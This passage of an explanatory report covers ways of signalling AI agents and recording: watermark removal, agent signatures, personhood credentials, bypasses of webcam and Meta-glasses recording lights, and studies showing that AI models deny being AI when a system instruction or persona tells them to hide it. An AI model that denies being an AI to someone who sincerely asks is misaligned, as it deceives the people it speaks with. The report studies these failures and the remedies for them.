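Even when content carries a watermark, an attacker may be able to remove it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the content. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two main assumptions: the attacker can judge whether an output is still good, and can make changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good. The attacker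 does not need to know the secret key.

Zhang and colleagues expect these assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also tested the result on three existing watermarking schemes for language models and removed all of the watermarks with only a minor loss of quality.

The theorem is about determined attackers. A watermark can still survive ordinary handling and catch people who don't try to remove it, who may be the majority. The theorem also doesn't imply that removal is always easy.

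The theorem probably matters less for agents' actions than for essays or pictures. When an agent can do a task in many equally good ways, there is room for a watermark, but also room to erase it by changing the actions. When there are only a few good ways, changes are more likely to spoil the task, but there is little room for a watermark. In either case, an owner who controls the agent can switch the watermark off instead of attacking it.

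### Websites as gatekeepers

If websites start requiring signatures, they will also have to decide whose to accept. Chan and colleagues expect that some services may reject agents without certain guarantees, for example about security. A large AI company would easily get onto a website's list of approved agents, but a student who built her own agent could sign every request correctly and still be refused because her domain was unknown. A website may also have commercial reasons to keep out agents that compete with its own, a concern raised in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity.

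A few companies could also end up deciding which agents can use much of the web. The draft lets websites leave the checking to an intermediary, and many already rely on Cloudflare to filter their traffic. If most of them kept its default settings, Cloudflare would in effect make that decision for them.

The draft addresses part of this worry. Anyone who controls a suitable web address can publish a key there without applying to a central registry or making arrangements with each website first. This is cheaper than buying a dedicated block of internet addresses, which Meunier and Major describe as expensive and slow, so it may help small operators more than large ones. The draft also provides no way for website operators to share their opinions of an agent. However, signing doesn't guarantee access, because the draft deliberately leaves that decision to each website.

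Defenders of signatures can also reply that websites already block automated visitors, often crudely. A website that can't distinguish two agents using the same cloud company may block both because one misbehaves. With signatures, it could block only the one that misbehaves. Whether small operators gain or lose therefore depends on whether websites use signatures to admit agents they would otherwise block or to exclude every agent they don't recognize.

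### The privacy of an agent's user

As people hand more of their activities to agents, information about what the agents do reveals more about the people who use them. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to monitor than humans, because a deployer sees all its users' activity in one place, and that governments or deployers could abuse this for surveillance. They suggest collecting less information about low-risk activities and sharing it as statistics where possible. An investigator seeking a particular person's records would have to show a compelling need and might also need an independent adjudicator's approval.

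Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie a key to an individual. If a company uses one key for all its customers' agents, a website can tell which company an agent comes from, but not which customer sent it, from the signature alone. People who run agents from their own domains don't get this protection. Changing keys regularly won't help them much, because websites identify a signer by the address where the key is published, and that address stays the same. These users can't easily avoid being tracked while staying independent, which gives large providers another advantage over small ones.

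The Commission wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for. It suggests the EU's digital identity wallets as one way to verify an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. But a newspaper doesn't need to know who sent an agent to read an article. One compromise is to sign ordinary requests in the name of the company providing the agent, and identify the user only when a transaction requires it, such as a dental booking.

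### Credentials that prove a person is human

The opposite approach is to let people prove they are human, instead of relying on agents to identify themselves. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a detailed design for this in 2024, which they called "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then issues one that the person can keep on a phone. When a forum requires proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The person has a different pseudonym on each website, so websites can't use the credential to link the person's accounts, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

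This approach doesn't depend on agents being honest, because a dishonest operator can leave out a signature but can't easily forge a credential. The limit of one credential per person also makes large networks of fake accounts hard to build, since someone who wants 10,000 accounts on a forum would need the credentials of 10,000 people.

People could sell their credentials or lend them to agents, so a credential proves only that a person once enrolled, not that a person is typing now. Supporters can reply that the limit still works against fake accounts in bulk, and that issuers could make credentials expire. This is a reasonable answer for a forum worried about thousands of bots, but it helps the receptionist less, because she is dealing with one agent that may be using its owner's credential with permission.

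Credentials could also shut out people who have no identity documents or smartphone, or who don't trust the issuer. Several issuers would give people more options and prevent any single issuer from excluding someone from much of the internet. But a person could then collect a credential from each issuer, which would weaken the limit. The cryptography stops issuers from seeing where people use their credentials, but not from refusing to provide them.

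The earlier example of 1,000 requests shows how hard it is to avoid excluding people. Suppose none of the 300 requests from agents has a credential. If half of the 700 requests from people have one, 650 requests have none, and 46% of those come from agents. If 90% of the requests from people have one, only 370 requests have none, and 81% of those come from agents. A missing credential is then fairly strong evidence of an agent, but a website that blocked every request without one would also block 70 requests from people.

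Personhood credentials also put the burden on the people disclosure signals are meant to help. A bystander who never chose to use AI would have to enrol with an issuer and carry a credential because other people use agents. That may be acceptable for signing an online petition, where fake signatures defeat the purpose, but it is harder to justify for reading the news.

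## Security tests of recording lights

In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) wrote a program that recorded video from the built-in iSight camera on older Apple computers without turning on the camera's green light. The light was wired to the camera and was supposed to come on whenever the camera sent pictures to the computer, so that even malware couldn't film secretly. The program didn't need an administrator's rights, so malware that a user had run by mistake could have done the same.

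Brocker and Checkoway's result covers the first generation of the built-in iSight, which Apple used in the iMac G5 and in early Intel-based iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until about 2008. They made no claim about later cameras. The light was wired to the camera's standby signal, and the wiring worked as designed, but software could make the camera ignore that signal and record with the light off.

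The affected computers included the MacBooks that the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students in 2008. Over 18 months, officials used remote-control software to take more than 30,000 pictures through these laptops' cameras. The first sign of this was the green light, which came on briefly with each picture. Brocker and Checkoway showed that different software could have taken the pictures without turning on the light.

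Users of a forum for people who spied through hacked webcams asked how to turn off the light and told each other this was impossible because the light was built into the hardware. One wrote that people had been trying for a very long time. The users were wrong about these models, so a long run of failed attempts is weak evidence that a light is secure.

Brocker and Checkoway recommended controlling the light entirely in hardware, for example by powering it together with the image sensor. They also wanted cameras to store their own software and reject any update without a valid digital signature. They opposed giving owners a switch for the light, which one Logitech webcam had, because malware could use it too. They acknowledged that a switch would have one good use, photographing a thief who is using a stolen laptop.

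An update to the camera's software could not close the security hole in computers already sold, because the camera's main chip would accept new software from the computer whatever it was already running. Brocker and Checkoway released a free program that blocked ordinary software from reprogramming the camera, but malware with full control of the computer could get around it. They reported the problem to Apple in July 2013. Apple's staff followed up several times but did not tell them of any plan to fix it.

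### The trade in altered glasses

A laptop's owner is usually in front of its camera and wants the recording light to work, but the owner of smart glasses is behind the camera and may want the light off.

Meta's first camera glasses, the Ray-Ban Stories of 2021, had a light 0.9 mm across. According to Meta's white paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a blinking 2 mm light and stop capturing if someone covers it. That check was meant to detect tape and similar covers, but people soon found that they could disable the light itself.

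404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who disabled the light for customers around the US. The altered glasses looked new and all their other functions still worked. *Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance* (24 October 2025) is an entry on this trade in an AI incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It classes the trade as an incident rather than a hazard because people were already selling altered glasses for covert filming. The entry's explanation is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the reporting. In May 2026 IPVM, a research firm that tests surveillance equipment, found that altered glasses still recorded.

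The customers Android Authority mentions include people who film encounters for an online audience, journalists in dangerous places, and ordinary owners who find the blinking annoying. A less irritating light might satisfy these owners, but not anyone who wants to film unnoticed.

None of these reports gives the number of altered pairs in use. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) quotes Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of augmented reality, as saying that only "a tiny minority" try to get around the protections. Meta says that millions of people use its glasses every day, so even a tiny minority could be a lot of people. If, hypothetically, there were five million owners and one in 1,000 had disabled the light, 5,000 pairs would be altered. People who disable the light probably film strangers more often than other wearers do, so altered glasses could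 account for a much larger share of covert filming than of sales.

### Meta's updates in July and August 2026

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced an update that disables the camera if its glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light. The update was mandatory and also applied to glasses that owners had already altered. Meta said no other kind of camera had this safeguard.

According to Kuo, the update went to second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, Oakley Meta glasses and a cheaper line called Meta Glasses. Kuo does not list the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Sources use "second generation" for different models, which makes the coverage harder to follow. Meta's July statement says that the older check for covered lights began with "our second generation of glasses". Its 2025 white paper used that phrase for the 2023 model, counting the Ray-Ban Stories as the first generation.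 *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead uses "second-generation" for the glasses that received the July update. A bystander would have to tell two similar-looking pairs apart to know which safeguards apply.

Meta also removes advertisements, posts and marketplace listings for tampering services from its own platforms, and may ban the accounts behind them. It says it takes legal action against sellers on and off those platforms. Its terms of service forbid owners from tampering with the light, but Kuo notes that a market for tampering exists.

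By the end of July, an Engadget reporter had tested the updated safeguard. *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature* found that second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses kept working with a cheap cover over the light and gave no warning. Outdoors, the covered light was undetectable, though a little of it was visible up close or from an angle. A different cover completely hid the light on Oakley Meta Vanguard sunglasses. Meta replied that it was exploring ways to detect such covers and disable the camera.

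Engadget's test disproves Meta's statement that covering the light automatically disables the camera, though one reporter with a few accessories can't establish how often people use them. The glasses check whether their own sensor registers a blockage, not whether a passer-by can see the light. The old MacBooks had a similar flaw, since their light depended on a signal that usually, but not always, matched what the camera was doing. Engadget tested covers and not broken lights, so its result does not show whether the new part of the July update works, and no outside test of that part appears to be public.

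On 27 August, Himel announced another fix, which stops the camera if someone covers the light during a recording. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) explains that the glasses had previously checked for a blocked light only when a recording began, so a wearer could cover the light afterwards and keep filming. Meta's 2025 white paper had already said that the glasses disable capture if the light is covered "when a user is actively capturing photos or videos". Many readers would have taken that to mean at any point during a recording.

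If a camera checks its recording light only at the start, nearly all of a ten-minute video is unprotected. The timing hardly matters for a photograph, which is almost instantaneous. Checking continuously uses more battery power, and the interval between checks limits how much a wearer can film before the camera stops. That would be about a second of video with a check every second, but it could be an entire short clip with a check every 30 seconds.

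Kuo points out that Meta has not published the interval or the detection method, or said whether the fix works the same way on all the models that received the July update. Outsiders therefore have to test each model to learn what the fix guarantees, and no such test appears to be public.

### What an update can repair

Brocker and Checkoway recommended designing the light so that software cannot control it. This stops remote attackers but not an owner, who has physical access to the device. Glasses can respond only to what their sensors detect, and the owner has access to the sensors too.

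A large advantage of updates is that they reach glasses already in use, whereas new hardware would protect only people filmed with new glasses. Meta issued two updates in about seven weeks, and the July one was designed to switch off cameras that owners had altered months earlier. But an update has to work with a device's existing sensors. If those can't distinguish a hidden light from a visible one, better software may not help.

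Kuo argues that Meta needs new hardware because its checks run on the same chip as the camera they are meant to control, in a device that the owner can modify. Himel says the effort people put into getting around the safeguard shows that the company's efforts are working. This argument is less persuasive because some methods take little skill or money. Kuo says a cheap cover takes much less effort than altering the glasses.

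A safeguard that shuts off the camera also affects owners who have done nothing wrong. According to Engadget, the camera shuts off permanently if the light is broken, so someone whose light breaks in a fall may lose the camera. A manufacturer could let authorised workshops make repairs, but it would then have to stop people from using the repair process to re-enable altered glasses.

Apple proposed a different approach in a US patent application published on 13 August 2026. According to Kuo, an isolated audio processor plays a sound when the device captures something, and a separate secure microphone confirms that the sound played. Kuo considers the design stronger than Meta's because ordinary software cannot reach the check. This is a good defence against malware, but an owner who opens the device could interfere with a microphone as well as with a light. Outsiders also have no product to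 test, because the design is only a patent application.

### Google's safeguards before launch

Google's smart glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. In July, eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) noted that Google had promised to detect tampering with the recording light but had not explained which uses of the camera turn the light on or what happens after tampering. Google's head of extended reality gave the company's answers in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026).

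The recording light on Google's smart glasses comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*). Sensors are designed to detect a covered or altered light and block capture. When the wearer asks Google's AI assistant, Gemini, about the scene, the glasses are designed to obscure bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image.

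Pogorelec calls these features design intentions and advises organisations to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Meta's experience supports that advice, because its glasses also checked for covered lights and the check had gaps. Google's announcement doesn't establish whether its sensors would detect the covers that Meta's missed, or whether they keep checking after a recording starts. Outsiders will be able to test both once they can buy Google's glasses.

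Google also requires wearers to agree not to cover the light or record people without permission, and it may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks these terms. Its app store bans apps that change how the light behaves, and its shopping and advertising policies ban the promotion of products that hide or disable recording lights. These policies could make tampering products harder to find, but sellers can still use other shops. Google can disable glasses only after it learns of a violation, and a successfully hidden light gives it little evidence of one.

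### Uses for which the maker leaves the light off

A light that nobody can disable still doesn't alert bystanders if the manufacturer chooses to leave it off. The light on Meta's newer glasses stays off when the wearer asks the AI assistant about the surroundings. Meta argues in its white paper that if the light blinked during every such request, people would get used to it and stop noticing when someone was recording photos or videos to keep. The company says it takes other steps for AI requests, such as removing key identifying information.

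The worry about habituation is reasonable, but the white paper cites no measurements to support it. A second light or a different pattern might also distinguish the two uses.

The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses turn on the light whenever the camera is in use, which Meta attributes to how they are built. These older glasses therefore give bystanders a more complete signal, but they are not on the list of models that received the July 2026 protection against broken lights.

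Future glasses may leave the light off much more of the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect sound continuously and take a picture every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask the AI about what happened. Executives have discussed leaving the light off while the glasses record, though the plans could change. Neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw recordings. Meta declined to comment on prototypes.

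### Detecting a microphone without a light

A separate device can sometimes check whether a sensor is on without relying on its light or the manufacturer's software. In *TickTock*, Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022) built one for laptop microphones. A digital microphone needs a steady electrical pulse, called a clock signal, to turn sound into data. The wires carrying this signal give off faint radio emissions, which a probe held against the laptop's case can pick up. The probe can therefore detect that the microphone is on even if malware reports that it is off.

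Someone first has to find the signal's frequency and the place where it leaks most strongly, once for each laptop model. Ramesh and colleagues did this for 27 of the 30 laptops they tested, including all the Lenovo, Dell, HP and Asus models. They failed on the other three, all MacBooks, probably because of the aluminium cases and short cables. Ten more MacBooks, tested with different equipment, gave no consistent signal either.

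On the 27 laptops where it worked, TickTock detected the microphone in 99.6% of measurements taken while the microphone was recording (17,480 of 17,550). It gave no false alarms in another 17,550 measurements taken while no recording program was running. In a live detection test on three laptops, it identified an active microphone 99.7% of the time when given half a second to decide.

Playing sound caused many false alarms. On 20 of the 27 laptops, using the speakers also turned on the clock signal that TickTock looks for. Across all 27, TickTock was correct only 26.2% of the time when the microphone was off and the speakers were in use. The rate was 83.4% for the six laptops released in 2019 or later. An older version of the Ubuntu operating system caused a similar problem on two laptops because it kept the clock signal running constantly.

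Suppose a laptop owner makes 10,000 checks while playing music, the microphone is secretly on in 100 of them, and TickTock still detects 99.6% of those. It would raise about 100 correct alarms and 7,300 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 1% of the time. On the newer laptops, about 1,640 alarms would be false, and an alarm would be right about 6% of the time. The absence of an alarm would still be strong evidence that the microphone is off, because TickTock would miss an active microphone less than once on average in the 10,000 checks. The owner could also stop the music and check again.

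Ramesh and colleagues had less success with 40 other devices, including phones, tablets, smart speakers and USB webcams. They found a usable signal on 21 of them, where TickTock detected an active microphone 86.2% of the time on average and raised no false alarms. Some phones have analogue microphones, which don't need a clock signal, and the short cables in small devices probably leak less. Four of the eight smart speakers kept the clock signal running even when they weren't recording.

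TickTock is for people who want to check their own devices. Its probe has to touch the device's case, so a passer-by could hardly use it on a stranger's glasses. It isn't designed to find a microphone hidden in a room. The prototype takes up part of a table, though its makers think it could shrink to the size of a USB stick.

Other tools that Ramesh and colleagues describe work at a distance. One detects hidden microphones from their wireless transmissions, so it would miss a device that only stores its recordings. Another detects the faint emissions of radio receivers that are secretly intercepting wireless traffic rather than recording sound. A bracelet emits ultrasound that prevents nearby microphones from recording intelligible speech. It could protect a bystander who doesn't know whether a microphone is on, but it would also interfere with recordings that people have good reason to make.

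## Tests of whether AI models admit to being AI

A receptionist who suspects that a caller is an AI can ask. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI models answer that question truthfully. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. They argue that a model should always say it is an AI when asked directly, which they call "disclosure by design".

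The argument for relying on a model's own answer starts from the weaknesses of other signals. A label on a chat window or a recorded notice at the start of a call is part of the deployer's interface, so a dishonest deployer can leave it out, and an honest one may forget it when connecting the same model to a phone line. A phone call also has no screen to keep a label visible. Watermarks need a detector, and detecting synthetic speech during a live call is still an unsolved problem. A model trained to answer truthfully when asked if it is an AI would do so in every product built on it.

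### Questions about identity and questions about role

Many people use AI for role-play and don't want constant reminders that they are talking to a machine. Gausen and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's identity, which is a fact, from its role, which is a function it can perform. "Are you a human?" is a question about identity, so the model must answer that it is an AI. "Are you a maths tutor?" and "Are you my girlfriend?" are questions about roles, so the model can say yes. "Are you a woman?" is also about a role, because a character can have a gender.

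A question such as "What was your childhood like?" assumes a human past but doesn't ask whether the model is an AI, so the model may answer in character. If the user steps out of the story to check, the model must step out too, and can then offer to continue.

These rules work better for someone who knows they are talking to an AI than for a bystander. A receptionist may find it rude to ask a caller whether they are human. If she instead asks about the caller's weekend, the rules let the model invent an answer. They also let it tell her that it is a woman, which she would naturally take to mean that it is a person.

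### How the test worked

Gausen and colleagues tested six models with typed questions: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next, and Hume's EVI, a voice system that also accepts text. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI with spoken questions. Each trial paired a system instruction (the text a deployer uses to configure a model before a conversation) with one question about identity.

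The 35 system instructions were of four kinds. Five told the model to be a helpful assistant. Ten gave it a character with a name, age and sex, such as a 45-year-old man called Marcus. Another ten also gave it a character but added an order to stay in character, and the last ten instead added an order to hide that it was an AI. Half of the instructions with characters were a sentence or two long, and the other half included a description of about 200 words.

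The team combined each instruction with 20 wordings of the question and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 cases per text model. For the spoken version, six synthetic voices read out each question, for a total of 42,000 cases per system.

GPT-4o sorted the answers into clear disclosures, ambiguous answers and claims to be human. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions and disagreed with two, both real disclosures that GPT-4o had missed. Only clear disclosures counted as successes, so the published rates don't separate lies from evasions such as "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything." The difference matters because a bystander may become more suspicious after an evasive answer but stop doubting after a confident lie.

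### How often the models disclosed

Most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time when instructed to be a helpful assistant, but EVI did so much less often. Giving the model a character reduced disclosure to less than half for most of the text models, although these instructions didn't mention hiding anything. Telling the model to stay in character reduced disclosure further, and longer descriptions generally did too.

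When instructed to hide that it was an AI, every text model disclosed it in less than 1.5% of its 2,000 cases. A deployer therefore needs no technical skill to make a phone agent built on one of these models pass as human.

The team then added the rule "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before each instruction to GPT-4o and EVI. When the instruction told the model to hide that it was AI, disclosure rates stayed below 25% and were often zero. In the other conditions, the rule helped with GPT-4o whenever the question was spoken, but when the question was typed, it helped only if the model had no character to play. With EVI, the rule helped with typed questions and made almost no difference with spoken ones. A provider that tests only the text version of a model can't assume that the phone version will behave the same way.

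Some of the failures with characters may be what the user wants. Someone who invents a character called Jane and asks her, as part of the story, whether she is human may want her to say yes. The test can't distinguish this user from a customer who doesn't know that a company gave its chatbot a name and an age. Gausen and colleagues would have the model tell both users it is an AI, because the customer may have no other way to find out and the storyteller can resume the story after a brief interruption.

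For the receptionist, "yes, I'm an AI" is strong evidence, because few humans would say it. The value of any other answer depends on how often AI callers disclose. Suppose one in five callers is an AI. If AI callers disclose 99% of the time when asked, a caller who doesn't disclose has about a 0.2% chance of being one. If they disclose half the time, the chance is 11%. If they disclose 1.5% of the time, it is almost 20%, practically the same as before she asked.

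These rates apply only to the models tested, and companies have released newer ones since. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the test included no model from Anthropic or Google. It also used only single questions in English, so it doesn't show how models respond when somebody asks again after an evasive answer. The team has published its code, and other researchers can use it to run the same test on current models.

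### Models with professional personas

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025), who works at Google, tested what 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal when people ask about their expertise. Each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, it also ran with no instruction and with an instruction that it was an AI assistant.

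In each conversation, Diep asked the model four questions about its knowledge, reasoning and limitations, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. Diep ran 50 conversations for each combination of model and instruction, which produced 19,200 answers.

The models revealed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional persona, but in an average of 36.2% when they had one. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser persona, 34.3% for the business owner, 26.5% for the musician and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. One model with the neurosurgeon persona described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

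Answers to the first question disclosed least often. Only 3.8% of the neurosurgeons' first answers admitted to being AI, so their answers to the other three questions must have averaged about 31%. For the financial adviser, disclosure rose from 35.4% in the first answer to an average of about 68% in the rest. A suspicious person may learn more by continuing the conversation. However, Diep always asked the same questions in the same order, so the later questions may have been more effective at prompting disclosure.

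The average rate at which individual models disclosed being AI in professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%. Larger models didn't disclose significantly more often than smaller ones, so a deployer can't get honest answers just by choosing a bigger model.

Diep never directly asked the models whether they were AIs. Under Gausen and colleagues' proposed rules, a model could claim to have attended medical school and still pass if it answered truthfully when asked about its identity. Diep's standard was easier to meet in another respect, because a description of the model's training counted as disclosure even if the model then stayed in character. One of the 16 models tested also did the grading, and its grades matched Diep's own on 168 of 177 answers (95%).

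In a second experiment, Diep varied the neurosurgeon instruction. With the original version, the models disclosed that they were AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised this only to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The effect of this more specific instruction varied widely between models, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5. Telling the models that they were role-playing a neurosurgeon lowered the overall rate to 12.4%.

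This result is more encouraging than that of the countermeasure Gausen and colleagues tried, probably because Diep's instructions didn't tell the model to hide that it was an AI. One extra sentence can help a deployer who gave an agent a human persona without thinking about disclosure, but it does little against a deployer who wants to deceive and is unlikely to add it.

### What developers' own rules require

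Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly relies on Claude's judgement, but it sets a firm rule about admitting to being AI. Claude must never deceive a person into thinking they are talking to a human, and must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". The rule, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, applies even when Claude is playing an AI character with another name.

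The word "sincerely" appears to allow the model to deny being an AI when a user asks as part of a game. It also requires the model to judge what the person means, which is harder on the phone with a stranger than in a story the user has set up. The receptionist isn't the agent's user, so the ban on denying may not literally cover her, but the ban on deceiving is worded broadly enough to cover her.

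OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A value this general doesn't by itself settle how a model playing a human should answer when asked if it is an AI. Diep's experiment suggests that the specific rule matters, since a general instruction to be honest barely changed the neurosurgeons' answers.

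Whether a disclosure rule works also depends on who can override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version of the Model Spec similar in practice to the old one. Only the Spec itself can set rules at the highest level, while users can explicitly override rules at the user level. A disclosure rule would protect the receptionist only if neither the company that configured the agent nor the patient who sent it could override the rule, because either might prefer that she not know she is dealing with an AI.

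A company's models may not follow the rules it publishes for them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Neither Diep nor Gausen and colleagues tested a Claude model, so their results don't show whether Claude follows Anthropic's rule.

### Training models and filtering their answers

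Gausen and colleagues suggest several ways to make disclosure more reliable, all of which developers already use to prevent other unwanted behaviour. One is reinforcement learning, in which people or another AI model score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers could give high scores to honest answers about the model's identity. However, the model might learn to scatter phrases such as "As an AI" through its answers, which would spoil role-play for people who want it.

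Developers could also write down the disclosure rule and train the model to use it to criticise and correct its own answers. Outsiders can read and debate a written rule, but it may not cover every situation and may conflict with other rules.

Adversarial training addresses the most serious failure in the test more directly. Developers give the model instructions designed to make it hide that it is an AI, and train it to disclose this anyway. They want the model to learn that a deployer may change its style and apparent expertise but not its answer when someone asks whether it is an AI. This training should work best against instructions similar to those it used, so developers would have to keep testing the model against new ones.

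An output filter is a separate program that looks for questions about identity and blocks or replaces false answers. A provider can update it without retraining the model, but it may miss an unusually worded question, and it is useless if the deployer can remove it. It works best when the model runs on the provider's servers and every answer must pass through the filter before reaching the deployer. Gausen and colleagues did not test a filter or any of the training methods, so how much each would improve disclosure is unknown.

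They also considered a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model disclose that it is an AI. The phrase would be easy to test and teach, but they decided against it. It would not protect people who had never heard of it, an English phrase would be less useful to speakers of other languages, and slight variations might not work. Anyone trying to suppress disclosure would also have a single, known phrase to target.

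### Voices that sound like robots

All these remedies depend on somebody asking. In early 2025, Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* proposed a remedy that works without a question. Every AI voice would pass through a ring modulator, a device or program that combines the voice with a low, steady tone. The BBC used one in the 1960s for the Daleks, the robotic villains of *Doctor Who*, and many people associate the effect with robots.

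Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a minimum strength of about 20%. The effect needs little computing power and works in real time, in any language, and on clips as short as a second, whereas a spoken notice helps only people who hear and understand it. If the provider applied the effect on its own servers, a deployer couldn't remove it just by changing the model's instructions.

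They published samples with their essay, and several readers said these sounded more like a bad connection or compressed audio than like a robot. This is a serious problem for a signal meant for phone calls, where bad connections are common. Others found the effect unpleasant, and one with slight hearing loss could barely understand the stronger version. Readers suggested a flatter, less expressive voice, or a bot that introduces itself as a bot. The European Commission's guidelines favour the spoken introduction and treat a distinctive tone only as a supplement.

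Schneier and Raghavan don't expect scammers to make their AI voices sound robotic. They argue that most AI voices will come from the popular services of large companies, so a standard among those companies would still cover most calls. One reader replied that the standard could make criminals more convincing. If people got used to AI voices sounding robotic, they might trust natural-sounding voices more, including scammers' voices. Self-disclosure could have the same effect if people came to expect any AI to admit to being one.

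### People who never ask and models that anyone can change

Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure on request can't help people who never think to ask. In their example, criminals clone a family member's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether they are talking to an AI. The researchers argue that reliable disclosure would still force scammers either to risk being asked or to work to suppress the answer, and that public campaigns could teach more people to ask.

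Admissions of being AI are currently easy to suppress, since a single instruction was enough with every text model they tested. The deterrent would work only if training or filters made models resist such instructions. Until then, a campaign teaching people to ask could do harm, because some would believe a false denial.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the provider's filter, or retrain it so that it no longer discloses that it is AI. Gausen and colleagues describe disclosure built into a model as the only mechanism that deployers can't remove by themselves, but that could become true only of models that stay on a provider's servers. Four of the six text models in their test, and all 16 of Diep's, are open-weight.

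Training models to disclose that they are AI could still make a difference for open-weight models, because retraining a model takes more work and skill than writing an instruction. It could also help when nobody means to deceive. Many of the models in both studies stopped disclosing just because they were given a name or a profession, and a business that calls its phone agent Sarah to sound friendly has no reason to retrain the model.

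## Experiments and surveys on whether people notice and understand the signals

The most direct evidence on whether people notice a recording light comes from laptops. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) brought 98 people into a university laboratory and told them the study was about how people do various computer tasks. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk on a laptop, then took a short test on paper at the same desk. Once during each task, the laptop's camera recorded for ten seconds and the blue light next to its lens came on.

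Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. 28% of participants mentioned the light or the camera for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper task. The researchers then showed them a list of events, most of which had not happened, and asked which ones had. 45% said a light had come on during the computer task, and 5% said so for the paper task. These higher figures roughly match the camera's recordings, in which 49% of participants looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task. But people outside a laboratory would not be prompted with a list, so the lower figures from the open question may better indicate how many would realise by themselves that something had happened.

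Everyone who looked at the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds, and most did so immediately. This suggests that people react mainly to a light coming on, which someone who enters the room during a recording has already missed. A blinking light comes on repeatedly, but in a pilot test, a light that blinked once every two seconds, the fastest the laptops allowed, did not do significantly better than a steady one. Meta says it tested how bright its glasses' light should be and how fast it should blink, but its announcement gives no results.

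### A bigger sign that people noticed but did not understand

Portnoff and colleagues then tested a much more prominent signal on 81 new participants. For 37 of them, only the blue light came on. For the other 44, a red, see-through camera symbol also appeared, blinked three times across the whole screen, and then shrank into a corner, where it kept blinking. When shown the list, 93% of the second group said they had seen the symbol during the computer task, while 41% of the first group said they had seen the light. For the paper task, the figures were 59% and 5%.

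The experiment doesn't establish that the symbol made more people aware of the recording, even though far more people saw it. During the computer task, 25% of those who had the symbol also reported that the webcam had begun recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the light. Several people in the symbol group described red arrows or shapes. During the paper task, the figures were 18% with the symbol and 5% with only the light. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

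Some participants may have stopped after ticking one item on the list, in which case these figures overstate the confusion. But in a survey by the same team, 19 of 492 internet users with webcams had seen the light come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of those 19 thought this was normal or somebody's mistake. The other person's computer had a virus that demanded money and switched on the camera to frighten its victims.

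### From a laptop to a stranger's glasses

A laptop user can see a recording light much more easily than most passers-by can. The laptop is within arm's length and faces its user, who is indoors and usually knows where the camera is. A passer-by may be several metres away in sunlight, with a second or two to spot a light on a frame that looks like any other. The paper task, in which people sat near the camera but looked elsewhere, is closer to the passer-by's situation.

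Suppose again that 100 people in smart glasses pass by and 10 of them are filming. If a bystander notices the light 45% of the time and sees no light on a wearer, the chance that the wearer is filming is about 6%. If the bystander notices it only 5% of the time, the chance is 9.5%, almost the same as the 10% they would assume without looking.

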